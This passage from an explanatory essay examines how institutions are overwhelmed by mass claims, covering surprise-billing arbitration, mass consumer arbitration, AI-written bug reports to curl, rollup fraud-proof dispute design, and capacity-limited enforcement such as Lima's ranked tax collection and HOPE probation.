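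Courts have so far rejected such suits. Judges in California, Texas and Georgia dismissed cases against HaloMD, mainly because the Act makes awards final, according to HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*. Judge Thrash also thought it highly improbable that providers and arbitrators had conspired to defraud the insurer. Some insurers are appealing. The judges did not decide how many of the disputes were ineligible.

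Arbitrators found 18% of disputes ineligible in 2025, while insurers had challenged 41%. The true share may be higher than 18%, because arbitration firms earn nothing for disputes they reject. Still, the law allows most of the disputes. If the 18% is right, removing every ineligible dispute would leave about 2.1 million, more than 90 times the forecast.

Virginia's arbitration system suggests that the high volume of federal disputes was avoidable. From May 2024 to May 2025, the state system handled 252 cases, and providers won 45% of them. Over roughly the same period, providers took more than 34,000 Virginia cases to the federal system. Anthem attributes the state system's lower volume to Virginia's explicit rules and guidance from its officials. The comparison is loose because the two systems hear different cases. Texas's state system, by contrast, received more than 500,000 cases in a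 year, though about two-thirds of them settled before arbitration.

### The rule of June 2026

A CMS spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that "the system is being gamed", Healthcare Dive reported. By then the government had adopted its main reform, whose best-known part made filing cheaper.

CMS's *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Final Rule* (2026) cut the administrative fee from $115 to $15 and lets filers combine more kinds of related services in one dispute, up to a new limit of 50. Arbitrators will have to decide within five business days whether a dispute is eligible. Insurers will have to state on each payment whether the federal system covers it. Both sides will have to send their negotiation notices through the government's website, so that anyone can check whether a negotiation took place. Some of these provisions take effect only once the website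 can support them.

HFMA reports that an earlier draft would have raised the fee to $150, or $75 for small disputes. The government lowered the fee instead because by law it may only cover the cost of running the system, and with millions of disputes a small fee brings in enough. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Agencies Finalize Overhaul of No Surprises Act Dispute Resolution Process*, officials also wanted to help small and rural providers and those with low-priced services.

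Duffy and White (2026) report in *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* that the agencies expect the lower fee to raise the number of disputes by about 30% and the other changes to remove at least half of the ineligible ones. Even if both forecasts are right, the total will probably rise. About 19 of every 100 disputes were ineligible in late 2025. Removing half of those leaves 90.5, and a 30% increase brings the total to about 118. If all 19 were removed, the total would still be about 105 after the increase.

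None of this changes how arbitrators choose between the offers. A bill that Representative Frank Pallone introduced in October 2026 would abolish the arbitration from 2028 and have insurers pay a set rate based on their median network prices. That would remove the reason to file, but providers would have to accept the rate even if it was too low.

### When each claim costs the company a fee

The government misjudged how many disputes its surprise billing rules would attract. Many American companies made the same mistake with contracts they wrote.

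Some companies' terms of service required customers and workers to bring any claim to private arbitration individually and barred them from joining a class action. The US Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). To keep arbitration affordable for individuals, the companies agreed to pay most of the fees, often $1,500 or more per case. This cost them little while hardly anyone filed.

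Then law firms began to recruit claimants online and file for all of them at once.

| Company and subject | Demands for arbitration | Fees the company faced |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, drivers' employment status (2018) | 12,501 | about $18.8 million |
| DoorDash, couriers' employment status (2019) | 6,250 | about $11.9 million |
| Uber, delivery charges on Uber Eats (2020–21) | about 31,000 | about $91 million |
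| Amazon, Alexa voice recordings (2020–21) | about 75,000 | tens of millions |

Companies owed these fees before an arbitrator had considered whether a claim was valid. A company that owes $1,900 to contest a $500 claim saves money by settling, even if it is sure to win. Mass filing can therefore extract money for worthless claims. It also gives people with valid small claims a power that the ban on class actions had taken from them. The fee is the same for valid and worthless claims, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

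When DoorDash refused to pay arbitration fees, 5,010 couriers asked a federal court in California to enforce the contract. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), Judge William Alsup ordered the company to arbitrate with them. DoorDash now wanted a collective procedure, which it had denied its workers, and Alsup wrote that "this hypocrisy will not be blessed". In 2022, a New York appeals court took the same view of the Uber Eats claims, holding that the fees resulted from Uber's own decision to forbid class actions. Uber had already settled with most of the drivers who demanded arbitration, at a cost it estimated at $146 million to $170 million before its 2019 stock market listing. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021, which let customers sue it in court again.

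Other companies kept arbitration but under a new fee structure. Since January 2024 the American Arbitration Association, the largest provider, has charged a flat fee of $8,125 for the company and $3,125 for the claimants together to open a mass case of 25 or more similar claims. A single arbitrator can then decide preliminary objections, such as whether the claimants were ever customers, before larger fees are due for individual cases. The lawyers must also affirm that the details they submit are correct. These rules remove much of the pressure to settle bad claims immediately, but a company facing thousands of good ones still has to pay for hearings or settle.

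Some contracts limit how many similar cases can go ahead at once. Verizon's terms allowed ten at a time, and one group had 2,712 claimants. In *MacClelland v. Cellco Partnership* (2022), a federal court calculated that at about seven months for each ten, the last of them would wait about 156 years, and it refused to enforce the terms.

Judges have since distinguished grouping cases from denying people a hearing. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected rules that would have bound customers to the results of a few test cases in which they had no say. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2025. But in *Jones v. Starz* (2025), the same appeals court let an arbitration provider combine more than 7,000 privacy claims before one arbitrator, because the claimants would still get their arbitration.

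Courts also disagree about whether to make companies pay arbitration fees. In *Wallrich v. Samsung* (2024), an appeals court in Chicago overturned an order that Samsung pay about $4 million in fees for some 35,000 claims. It held that the claimants had not proved they had arbitration agreements, and that the arbitration provider's rules let the provider decide what to do about unpaid fees. California requires companies to pay within 30 days or risk losing the right to arbitrate. Its Supreme Court upheld that law in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025) but excused delays that are not deliberate.

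### When writing a dispute takes no effort

Filing a dispute takes effort even when it is free. That effort discourages many people with good cases, but it also protects reviewers from people who would file anything if it were easy. HaloMD does this work for providers, and an AI model can do it for almost anyone.

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, were affected early. From 2019 they paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless text from AI models, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real flaw. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had done so.

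Three or four of the seven people on the security team each spent at least half an hour on every report, which might have taken the reporter a few minutes. When 5% of reports described real flaws, the team spent about 30 hours for each real flaw, compared with about 10 hours at 15%. By mid-January 2026 the project had received 20 reports that year, up from about two a week in mid-2025. Seven of them had arrived within 16 hours, and none of those described a security flaw. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of that month.

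By spring 2026, Stenberg was saying that the worthless reports had mostly gone and that a large number of good ones had replaced them, nearly all written with AI. He was spending hours a day on them. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but the models also improved a great deal over those months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Good AI tools could already find real bugs in September 2025, when a researcher named Joshua Rogers used them to send the project a long list of possible bugs that led to about 50 fixes.

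The team had too many reports to read in both periods, but each period needed a different remedy. Worthless reports waste the reader's time, so the project should ideally prevent them or reject them quickly. Valid reports describe flaws the project would want to fix if it had the staff, and preventing those reports would leave the flaws for attackers to find.

Tribunals face the same two problems and are less able to tell them apart. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers, received about 40,000 applications in the year to June 2024 and about 44,000 in the year to June 2025. Its president, Adam Hatcher, expected more than 50,000 the following year and blamed AI for part of the increase. An AI model can help a dismissed worker who would otherwise have given up, but it can also write a confidently worded application for someone with no case. The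 totals don't distinguish between the two. To find out how many of each it receives, the commission could compare how often applicants succeeded before and after AI tools became common, as curl did.

### Whom each remedy deters

A flat fee deters small claims more than large ones, whether or not the claims are valid. A $115 fee is more than half the value of a $200 service but a trivial part of a $50,000 operation. Raising the fee would hardly affect the surgeons with the largest awards. The Tennessee Hospital Association warned CMS that a higher fee would hurt small practices and rural hospitals most, HFMA reports.

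A fee can better separate weak disputes from strong ones if it depends on who files and who wins. Since April 2025, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks and insurers, has charged lawyers and claims companies £250 for each complaint after their first ten in a year, or £75 if the customer wins. Individuals who complain for themselves still pay nothing. The fee deters firms from filing weak complaints in bulk, but they may also turn away customers whose good cases are hard to prove. Duffy and White suggest Congress could allow higher or tiered fees for disputes over surprise bills.

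Making the loser pay should deter weak cases most if reviewers choose correctly, because strong cases will then seldom lose. In the surprise billing system, providers lose only 15% of the time, so a $600 arbitrator's fee costs them an average of $90 per dispute, while insurers lose 85% of the time and pay an average of $510. The rule was meant to encourage compromise, but it mainly puts pressure on insurers, who started almost none of the disputes. Penalties for losing also frighten honest people who can't afford the risk, such as a worker with a good case and no savings. The bonds that losers forfeit in blockchain disputes create the same problem.

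Batching deters hardly anyone. It lowers the cost of handling valid disputes that resemble each other. TechTarget notes that under earlier, stricter rules, a single patient's visit could lead to several arbitrations. But batching also makes filing less expensive, especially for a company with thousands of similar bills, while a small practice may never have enough to fill a batch. The limit of 50 keeps each dispute manageable for the arbitrator, and it means a large filer has to pay several fees where one might have been enough. The largest batch in 2023 and 2024 contained 453 services.

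Identity checks work against people who file under false names, file the same dispute twice or claim to represent someone they don't. The government's new filing website will verify users and admit only those in the United States, according to CMS's *IDR Gateway* (2026). That may stop some careless or fraudulent filing, but it will also shut out honest providers' billing staff who work abroad. HaloMD and Team Health file openly, so verifying their identities will not reduce the number of disputes they file. But knowing who filed each dispute would let CMS track how many of each company's disputes turn out to be ineligible. It could then charge companies with poor records more, or examine their disputes first, and leave everyone else alone.

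## Dispute protocols designed for an attacker

The officials who planned for 22,000 disputes over medical bills expected most parties to settle. Engineers who build payment systems on blockchains can't assume that, because their systems hold billions of dollars and anyone in the world can file a claim or a dispute under an invented name. These systems still accept claims unless someone disputes them, but the engineers try to calculate in advance what a hostile party could do under that rule and how much an honest party would have to spend to respond.

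### A week to object

A blockchain is a public record kept by thousands of computers that check each other's work by repeating it. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs this way, which makes them hard to tamper with but slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup moves most of this work off Ethereum. An operator carries out a batch of transactions on an ordinary computer, then posts them on Ethereum with a short claim about the result, such as how much money each user now has. Ethereum doesn't check the claim. If nobody disputes it within about a week, it takes effect and users can withdraw their money. The three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025 (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025, *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*).

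The transactions are public, and running the same program on them always gives the same result, so anyone can act as a checker (validator) by rerunning it. A checker who gets a different result posts it with a bond, and a program on Ethereum settles the dispute. Yee, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* that one honest checker is enough to keep the operator honest.

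### Halving the disagreement

Repeating the whole computation would be too much work for the referee, so it makes the two parties find the exact point where they differ. In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe the basic procedure. Suppose Daria and Charlie agree on the starting point of a computation of 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. Daria claims that it leaves Alice with 50 ether, Ethereum's currency, and Charlie claims that it leaves her with 5.

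Daria has to post the state of the computation at the halfway mark, in the form of a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. If Charlie's own halfway state matches, the error must be in the second half. If it doesn't, there is an error in the first half. He picks the half he disputes, Daria posts the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the procedure. After 40 rounds a single step is left, and the parties agree on what went into it but not on what came out. The referee carries out that one step, and whoever was wrong loses the bond. (Daria can shorten the dispute by posting 15 intermediate points at a time, which divides the disputed stretch by 16 and reduces 40 rounds to ten.)

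An honest party who can run the program knows the right answer to every question, so always wins if the answers arrive in time. Each side has a clock that runs only during its own turns, as in chess, and loses if the clock runs out. The moves take a few hours altogether, but the clock allows about a week because an attacker might keep an opponent's messages off Ethereum for days.

### Why checkers stop checking

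None of this helps if nobody is checking. Let c be the cost of checking one claim, R the payment for a successful challenge and q the probability that the operator has cheated. For someone interested only in the payment, checking is worthwhile when

qR > c.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, assumes that a diligent checker costs $600 a month, or about $0.139 for every ten minutes. If a successful challenge paid $10,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), checking would be profitable only if the operator cheated at least once every 500 days or so. If ten checkers had to share the payment, that threshold would rise to about once every 50 days. An operator who stays honest for years therefore gives each checker a reason to stop, and once they have all stopped, a false claim will go through.

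Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, and it has the same structure as the inspection game between the insurer and the claimant. Yee and colleagues add that even when checking takes little work, assuming that somebody else has done it takes less. Outsiders can't see the problem, because a rollup goes for months without a dispute whether it has ten diligent checkers or none.

Arbitrum replies that people with money in the rollup have far more to protect than a reward. This gives a firm with $100 million at stake good reason to spend $600 a month on checking, though each such firm can still hope that another will do the checking instead. Arbitrum accepts that honest checkers may free-ride and suggests that later versions could reward them for checking.

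### Testing for attention

Lee proposes to penalize idle checkers directly. Each time the operator posts a result, the program on Ethereum decides at random whether to hold a test and picks one registered checker to take it. The operator's fingerprint is itself a combination of two other hashes, which a checker who has run the transactions will know. The chosen checker must submit those two hashes before a deadline or lose a penalty F. If there are N checkers and a test takes place with probability t in each period, staying idle costs a checker tF/N on average, so the tests keep everyone working when

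c ≤ tF/N.

With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of ten-minute periods is enough. That is about two tests every five days, and each checker would face one roughly every 75 days. With 100 checkers, the tests would have to be ten times as frequent.

The probability of cheating, q, doesn't appear in this condition, so a long period of honesty no longer weakens the incentive to check. Lee also considers an operator who can manipulate the random draw to avoid a test whenever a claim is false. This wouldn't help, because the tests during honest periods would already have kept the checkers checking.

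The model assumes that only a checker who did the work can answer. In practice, a lazy checker might get the two hashes from a diligent one. One person could also register as ten checkers, run the transactions once and answer for all ten.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, analyse the problem of multiple registrations in schemes that pay people for proving they ran the transactions. Let e be the cost of running them and d the extra cost of proving it under one more name. If the total reward doesn't shrink as registrations increase, the number of independent operators A that it can sustain with one registration each is limited by

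A ≤ 1 + 2d/e.

When registering another name costs little, an existing operator can collect more of the reward by adding names than a newcomer can by buying a computer. Anchuri and colleagues measured d at $0.91 an hour on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, with the default settings. At that level, the network would sustain at most two independent operators. Making the underlying record 16 times longer would raise d and allow 29 operators. A reward that fell once registrations passed a target could sustain 30 without the longer record. Both remedies still depend on operators not sharing their results.

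### Winning a dispute and losing money

A larger payment R would seem to be the simplest way to encourage checking. But Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, shows that the operator can take much of it back. Suppose the winner of a dispute receives a share α of the operator's deposit D, plus the collateral the operator put up for that dispute. A cheating operator who also has a checker's account can dispute his own false claim and collect the winnings. His loss is then only

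(1 − α)D,

which is nothing at all if the winner receives the whole deposit. An honest checker who filed at the same time has paid transaction fees for no return.

Even without a checker's account, the operator could auction the right to win first. The checkers would bid almost the whole reward, since those who lose the auction get nothing. In Lee's model, the winner of an auction with n bidders keeps an average of

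μ/(n + 1) − k,

where μ is the range of values that different checkers place on the reward, and k is the cost of taking part. If μ is $1,000 and k is $150, the winner gains $50 with four bidders and loses $50 with nine. The losing bidders are each out $150 in either case, so a checker who allowed for the chance of losing would be even less willing to enter. More competition among checkers makes disputing less profitable for them.

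The false claim still fails in all these cases, and no user loses money. The harm comes later, because the operator can afford to try again and honest checkers have learned that winning a dispute isn't profitable. Lee suggests delaying the reward, or having parties submit sealed entries and open them afterwards.

Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives a similar reason for paying defenders only 1% of what the attacker loses, which is that an attacker can sometimes profit by placing the honest bonds as well. The other 99% goes to a common treasury, whose managers may use some of it to reward defenders further. The low payout makes it expensive for an operator to dispute his own claim, but it also reduces R, and checkers stopped checking because R was small. With only 1% guaranteed, Arbitrum has to rely mostly on people who check for other reasons.

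### Running down the defender

An attacker who can't win an individual dispute can start so many that the honest side runs out of money, computing power or time. Alvarez and colleagues describe how this could have happened under Arbitrum's original rules, which allowed each party one dispute at a time. An attacker places one bond on a false result and, under other names, N − 1 bonds on the correct one. If he can control the order of the disputes, he pits his own accounts against each other first and has those backing the correct result lose on purpose, as slowly as the time limits allow. The honest party then has to wait about 2N challenge periods, or 20 weeks with ten bonds and one-week periods.

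Running all the disputes at once would shorten the wait, but every honest party would then have to fight every attacker separately. Ten honest parties facing 100 false claims would have 1,000 disputes to conduct. They couldn't safely leave the disputes to one party, because that party might be the attacker in disguise and lose deliberately. Arbitrum dealt with this by admitting only about a dozen approved, well-known participants, so its security depended on restricting who could take part.

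Newer designs prevent a party from losing on purpose. Each party must commit at the start to a fingerprint of the computation's whole history, including every intermediate state, and the referee rejects any later move that doesn't match it. A party that has committed to the true history can then make only true moves. Because it no longer matters who makes those moves, strangers can take over from each other mid-dispute, and the honest side needs only one initial bond however many people belong to it.

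BoLD, which Arbitrum adopted in February 2025, combines this idea with simultaneous disputes. It settles any number of false claims within two challenge periods, or about 14 days from the original claim, but the defender's costs grow in proportion to the attacker's. Fingerprinting every step of a very long computation would take too much computing, so the parties work through three levels, first comparing histories at wide intervals and then looking more closely at the stretch where they differ. Arbitrum requires a bond of 3,600 ether at the top level, 555 at the next and 79 at the lowest.

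Bond sizes matter because an attacker who places N bonds at one level can force the defender to place N at the level below, without placing any there. Making each bond about six or seven times as large as the one at the level below limits the defender's share of the expense. Arbitrum calculates that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every $1 of defence, even when transaction fees are very high. An attacker willing to lose $1 billion could therefore force the defenders to raise about $155 million. The defenders would get their bonds back, but they would first have to raise the money in time. Arbitrum considered a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and rejected it because opening a challenge would have required a million ether, then worth $2.56 billion.

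The top bond also has to cover the harm to bystanders, because a dispute delays everyone's withdrawals. In October 2024 Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion, so at 5% interest a week's delay would cost its users about $3.3 million. The bond of 3,600 ether was then worth about $9 million. Few people can put up that much, so Arbitrum's rules let strangers pool their money behind a claim that each of them has checked. Even so, the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* says the guarantee holds only if at least one honest party still has resources left.

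### A slower defence that costs less

Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, accept a longer delay in return for a much cheaper defence. They work for Cartesi, which develops a rival to Arbitrum. In Dave, all the claims enter a tournament and meet in small groups, so with groups of four the honest claim never faces more than three opponents at once. A claim that misses its deadlines may have been blocked by an attacker, so the referee doesn't eliminate it until it has failed K times. Nehab and colleagues prove that with N claims in groups of G, the number of rounds stays below

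13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N).

The delay grows only logarithmically with the number of claims. With groups of four, K = 21 and rounds of 18 hours, Nehab and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 22 days for 16 claims and 35 days for a million. If the attacker also blocks the defender's messages for a total of one week, the worst case for a million claims rises to 50 days. Their advertised range of "2–5 challenge periods" therefore excludes the longest delays in their own table.

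They also compare what an attack costing 3 million ether would require of the honest side.

| Protocol | Bond (ether) | Other costs (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| Cartesi's earlier tournament, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

These are a competitor's estimates, but the ratio in the last row is close to Arbitrum's own figure of 6.46. Earlier in 2024, Alvarez and colleagues, who develop Arbitrum, had calculated that eight false claims at each stage could hold up a two-level version of Cartesi's earlier tournament for 16 weeks. Dave avoids this by using a single level, with a cryptographic proof of the final, larger step.

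The choice between BoLD and Dave depends on which failure would do more damage. Under BoLD, an attacker who outspends the defenders by more than the ratio could win and take everything in the rollup. Under Dave, more money buys the attacker only a little more delay, but users may have to wait more than a month for their withdrawals. A later design, *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), also uses a tournament and lets the honest side pay for each round with the bonds it won in the previous one, so it needs the same amount of money at the start however many opponents appear.

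### Paying to keep a defender silent

A defender with enough money for the bonds still has to get each move onto Ethereum. Every 12 seconds, a batch of transactions called a block is added to the record, and the participant who assembles it decides what goes in. An attacker could bribe these participants to exclude the defender's moves until her time runs out.

Berger and colleagues, most of whom work for Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum, treat this as a bidding contest. The defender needs N moves accepted within T blocks, and in each block the attacker sees her offer and can match it. If her budget is D, the attacker can be sure of winning only with a budget of at least

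((T − N + 1)/N) × D.

The defender's best plan is to offer D/N in every block, where D is her budget and N is the number of moves she has to make. She needs to succeed in only N blocks, while the attacker has to match her offer in all but N − 1 of the roughly 50,000 blocks in a week. A BoLD dispute takes at most about 60 moves, so the attacker needs roughly 832 times her budget. A defender with about $12 million could therefore hold off an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, which is about what Arbitrum held.

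About 2% of blocks come from participants whose software simply takes the transactions with the highest fees. An attacker can keep the defender out of one of these blocks only by filling the whole block at a higher price, which costs about 60 times what the defender offers. Accounting for these blocks reduces the defender's budget to $5.6 million. A proposal to let about 20 participants per block each insist on including a transaction would reduce it to below $1 million.

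By the same formula, shortening the challenge period from a week to one day would raise the amount the same defender needs to about $84 million, because the attacker would have far fewer blocks to buy. The model is simplified. It doesn't include the rise in Ethereum's base fee when blocks stay full, or an attacker who opens several disputes to increase the number of moves the defender must make.

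An attacker may not need bribes if honest people's claims can fill the blocks. *Flood & Loot* (Harris and Zohar, 2020) described this danger in the Lightning Network, where pairs of people lock up bitcoin in a channel and then pay each other privately. Either party can claim what it is owed on the Bitcoin blockchain, but the design assumes that few will need to at once. In the attack, one person routes many payments through many victims and then refuses to settle, so all the victims must file claims before the same deadline. Bitcoin's blocks can't hold them all, and the attacker takes back the money from late claims. Attacking 85 channels at once was enough to guarantee some theft.

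Lightning developers later let users raise the fee on a claim when the blockchain is busy, instead of setting it in advance. A victim can now pay to have a claim processed sooner. But higher fees don't add space to the blockchain, so if enough people have to file at once, some will still be late.

### What a human tribunal can borrow

Arbitrum's method of setting its top bond would suit many institutions. A fee for medical-bill arbitration covers the cost of running the system, whereas a bond can reflect the delay that a bad dispute imposes on everyone else in the queue, and an honest party gets it back. The 1% rule also illustrates why any tribunal that wants to pay the winner out of the loser's money should first check whether the same person could be on both sides.

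Institutions can also limit the resources a defender needs. A tribunal could cap the number of cases one party has to answer at a time, as Dave does, though a cap can leave honest claimants waiting for decades, as Verizon's limit of ten shows. Letting one defence answer many false claims is harder, because people's cases are rarely identical in the way copies of a computation are. Attention tests need less adaptation. An insurer whose reviewers almost never find fraud can occasionally give them cases with a known answer, like the seeded tests other inspectors use, so that the reviewers' pay or standing doesn't depend on how often claimants cheat.

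Large bonds are harder to use in other settings, because they are safe for honest people only when the referee is almost never wrong. In a rollup, an honest party with enough money and a working computer is sure to get the bond back and loses only some interest. If a tribunal decided 5% of good cases wrongly and required a $20,000 deposit, a worker with a good claim for $1,000 would lose $50 on average by filing, even if she could raise the deposit.

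The rollup's referee is so accurate because it only decides whether a program gives a certain result from inputs that both sides accept. Nobody can divide the question of whether a patient needs an operation into a trillion steps and test one of them. The method also wouldn't have helped the Danish tax authority, SKAT, with its refund claims, because the arithmetic on the forms was correct and the error was in the starting assumption that the applicants had owned the shares.

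Some human disputes have this form, at least in part. If two firms keep records of the same million payments and their totals differ, they can compare subtotals for each half of the list, keep halving a part where the subtotals differ, and reach a mismatched payment in about 20 comparisons. Someone must then find out which firm recorded that payment correctly, but only has to investigate one payment at a time.

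## When many people break the rules at once

An attacker who floods a rollup with false claims has to plan and pay for it, but ordinary rule-breakers can overwhelm an enforcer without any planning. A police force or tax office can punish only so many people at a time, and beyond that number, each new violation makes punishment less likely for everyone. Mark Kleiman, a crime policy scholar, calls this enforcement swamping in *When Brute Force Fails* (2005). He compares offenders to prey animals, which are safer in a herd, and sees the same logic in a riot.

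### Two stable states

Suppose 100 people are subject to a rule, the authority can punish ten of them a month, and each person obeys only if the risk of punishment is at least 50%, which is the deterrence condition when the loss equals the gain. If the authority picks at random among v violators, each one's risk is 10/v, capped at 100%.

| Violators | Risk for each | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
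| 5 | 100% | They stop |
| 20 | 50% | The threat just holds, and they stop |
| 25 | 40% | Others join in |
| 100 | 10% | Everyone carries on |

If there are 20 violators or fewer, the number falls to zero. If there are more than 20, it rises to 100, even though the people, the rule, the penalty and the staff are the same. Both outcomes then persist. When everyone obeys, the authority punishes nobody, but anyone who violated the rule alone would certainly be punished. When everyone violates the rule, the authority punishes ten people every month and everyone keeps violating it.

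This makes a quiet period hard to interpret. A manager who sees no violations may cut the capacity from ten punishments to five and see no change. But the threat now fails once 11 people violate together, instead of 21. Restoring compliance also takes more capacity than maintaining it. With 100 people violating, the authority would need 50 punishments a month to bring the risk back up to 50%, though it would rarely need that many once people obeyed again.

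Peter Ordeshook raised this kind of interdependence as an objection to Tsebelis's game with a single driver. Bond and Hagerty (2009) build a model around it in *Preventing crime waves*. They assume that an agency's staff is fixed in advance, because hiring and training inspectors takes time. A tax office that plans to audit every return with deductions above $100,000 can't do so if unusually many people file such returns. Their model has one equilibrium without crime and another with a crime wave. In the crime wave, punishing moderate offences somewhat less than severe ones always helps, because it gives people who will offend anyway a reason to choose the lesser offence. When crime is low, the same leniency can do more harm than good by making moderate offences attractive to people who would otherwise obey.

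Crokidakis (2026) adds social disapproval to a model of rule-breaking and also finds two stable states when the social feedback is positive. The population switches suddenly between them once violations pass a threshold. Real populations may change more gradually, because some people obey and others violate almost regardless of the risk. If people differ enough, there may be only one stable state.

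### Punishing people in a known order

The authority in the example could recover by carrying out 40 more punishments a month. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains how it might recover without them, summarizing *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, a paper he wrote with Beau Kilmer.

The simplest game has two players, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the authority can punish only one violation per round. Al chooses first. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of paying $15, an average of $7.50, which is less than the $10 cost of obeying. Al can work out that if he violates, Bob will too, so both violate and the authority punishes one of them every round.

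Now the authority announces that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al would certainly face the $15 penalty if he violated, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he would certainly be punished too, and he also obeys. The authority no longer has to punish anyone, even though its capacity hasn't changed.

The 100 people can be brought back to obedience in the same way:

1. The authority warns ten people that it will punish them before anyone else. Each of them faces certain punishment however many others violate, so all ten obey.
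2. The authority still has its ten punishments, so it warns ten more. The first ten stay at the front of the order, but while they obey they use up nothing.
3. It repeats this until it has warned everyone. After ten rounds all 100 people obey.

In computer simulations, Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrating punishment in this way reduced the amount needed to restore compliance, especially if warnings came first. Without a warning, the people at the front of the order would learn their position only when the authority punished them, and punishing them uses up some of its limited capacity to punish.

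The argument depends on people being able to obey. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, suppose that a share q of people cannot comply, whatever the threat, and that the authority can punish a share α of everyone. In a large population, the order then works only for the first

α/q

of the people in it, or for everyone if α is larger than q. With ten punishments for 100 people, α is 10%. If 5% of people can't comply, the authority can deal with all of them and the order holds. If 20% can't, about ten of the first 50 people will use up every punishment, and the other 50 have nothing to fear.

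Chassang and his co-authors also tested the game in a laboratory. Announcing an order of priority for audits produced more compliance than choosing whom to audit at random, but less than the theory predicts. Random audits did not reliably cause compliance to collapse, so the bad equilibrium is a risk but not certain. Telling players their current place in the order helped more than telling them what share of the others had complied.

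Punishing people in a set order means treating two people who did the same thing differently. Chassang and colleagues think this is acceptable because everyone who complies gets the same treatment. A larger problem is that people late in the order can break the rules freely until their turn comes. A tax office can tolerate that for a few months, but police can't tolerate it for assaults.

### Late taxpayers in Lima

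The closest field test took place in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, between April and September 2021. The district could send thousands of legal warnings a month but could garnish, or take money directly from, only about 400 people's bank accounts. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang randomly divided 13,432 late payers of property tax into two groups (*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, 2024).

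In one group, the district followed its usual practice: it notified everyone at once, sent most of them a legal warning, waited a few months and then garnished mainly those who owed the most. In the other group, it ranked people by how much it could expect to collect for each garnishment it might have to make. It gave the first 400 a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would garnish them. It told the next 400 that their turn would come within 12 weeks. Each week, as people paid, others moved up.

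The district made 533 garnishments in the ranked group and 531 in the unranked group. It collected 9.2% more tax from the ranked group, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few very large payments, while sending that group about a third as many notices and legal warnings. The district then adopted a simpler version of the ranking.

The gain is useful but far smaller than the one in the example. Taxpayers took weeks to respond, so the district's capacity stayed committed to outstanding threats, and it had to garnish many of them anyway. Jesús María also usually collects most of its tax in the end, so compliance had not collapsed before the trial. And taxpayers responded about as strongly to the ordinary legal warnings, which the district often failed to enforce, as to a place in the first 400. A strategic actor who knew how few garnishments the district could make would have been less likely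 to respond to the warnings.

### Probation in Hawaii and four other states

Probation lets a convicted person stay out of prison on conditions such as avoiding drugs and keeping appointments with a probation officer. Hawken and Kleiman's *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009) presents ordinary probation as an example of swamping. Officers don't have time to report every violation, nor courts to hear every report. Probationers learn that most violations go unpunished, so they commit more.

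In October 2004 Judge Steven Alm began a different system in Hawaii, called HOPE, with 35 probationers. A judge warned them in court that every violation would bring a penalty, typically a few days in jail. They phoned a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they had a drug test that day. The tests were random and happened about six times a month, while ordinary probation had one a month on a known date. Officers reported violations on a two-page form, which saved them hours of writing, and most hearings were held within 72 hours.

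HOPE participants needed more supervision than other probationers at first, but less after a month or two. This let the program expand in stages, as Kleiman recommends, and it reached about 1,500 people in four years. Hawken and Kleiman advise other programs to start small too, because a program that begins with too many violators can't punish them all.

An evaluation of the pilot compared 940 participants with 77 people on ordinary probation. Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that the share of participants' drug tests that were positive fell from 53% to 9% in three months, while the comparison group's share rose from 22% to 33%. The two groups clearly differed from the start. Officers had picked people they considered high-risk for the pilot, and some of them might have improved anyway. A smaller trial is better evidence because it assigned ordinary probationers at random and followed them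 for a year. In that trial, 13% of the HOPE group's tests were positive, compared with 46% of the control group's.

The US government then paid for a larger randomized trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) gives its results.

| | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary | Four states, HOPE | Four states, ordinary |
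|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| New arrests | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

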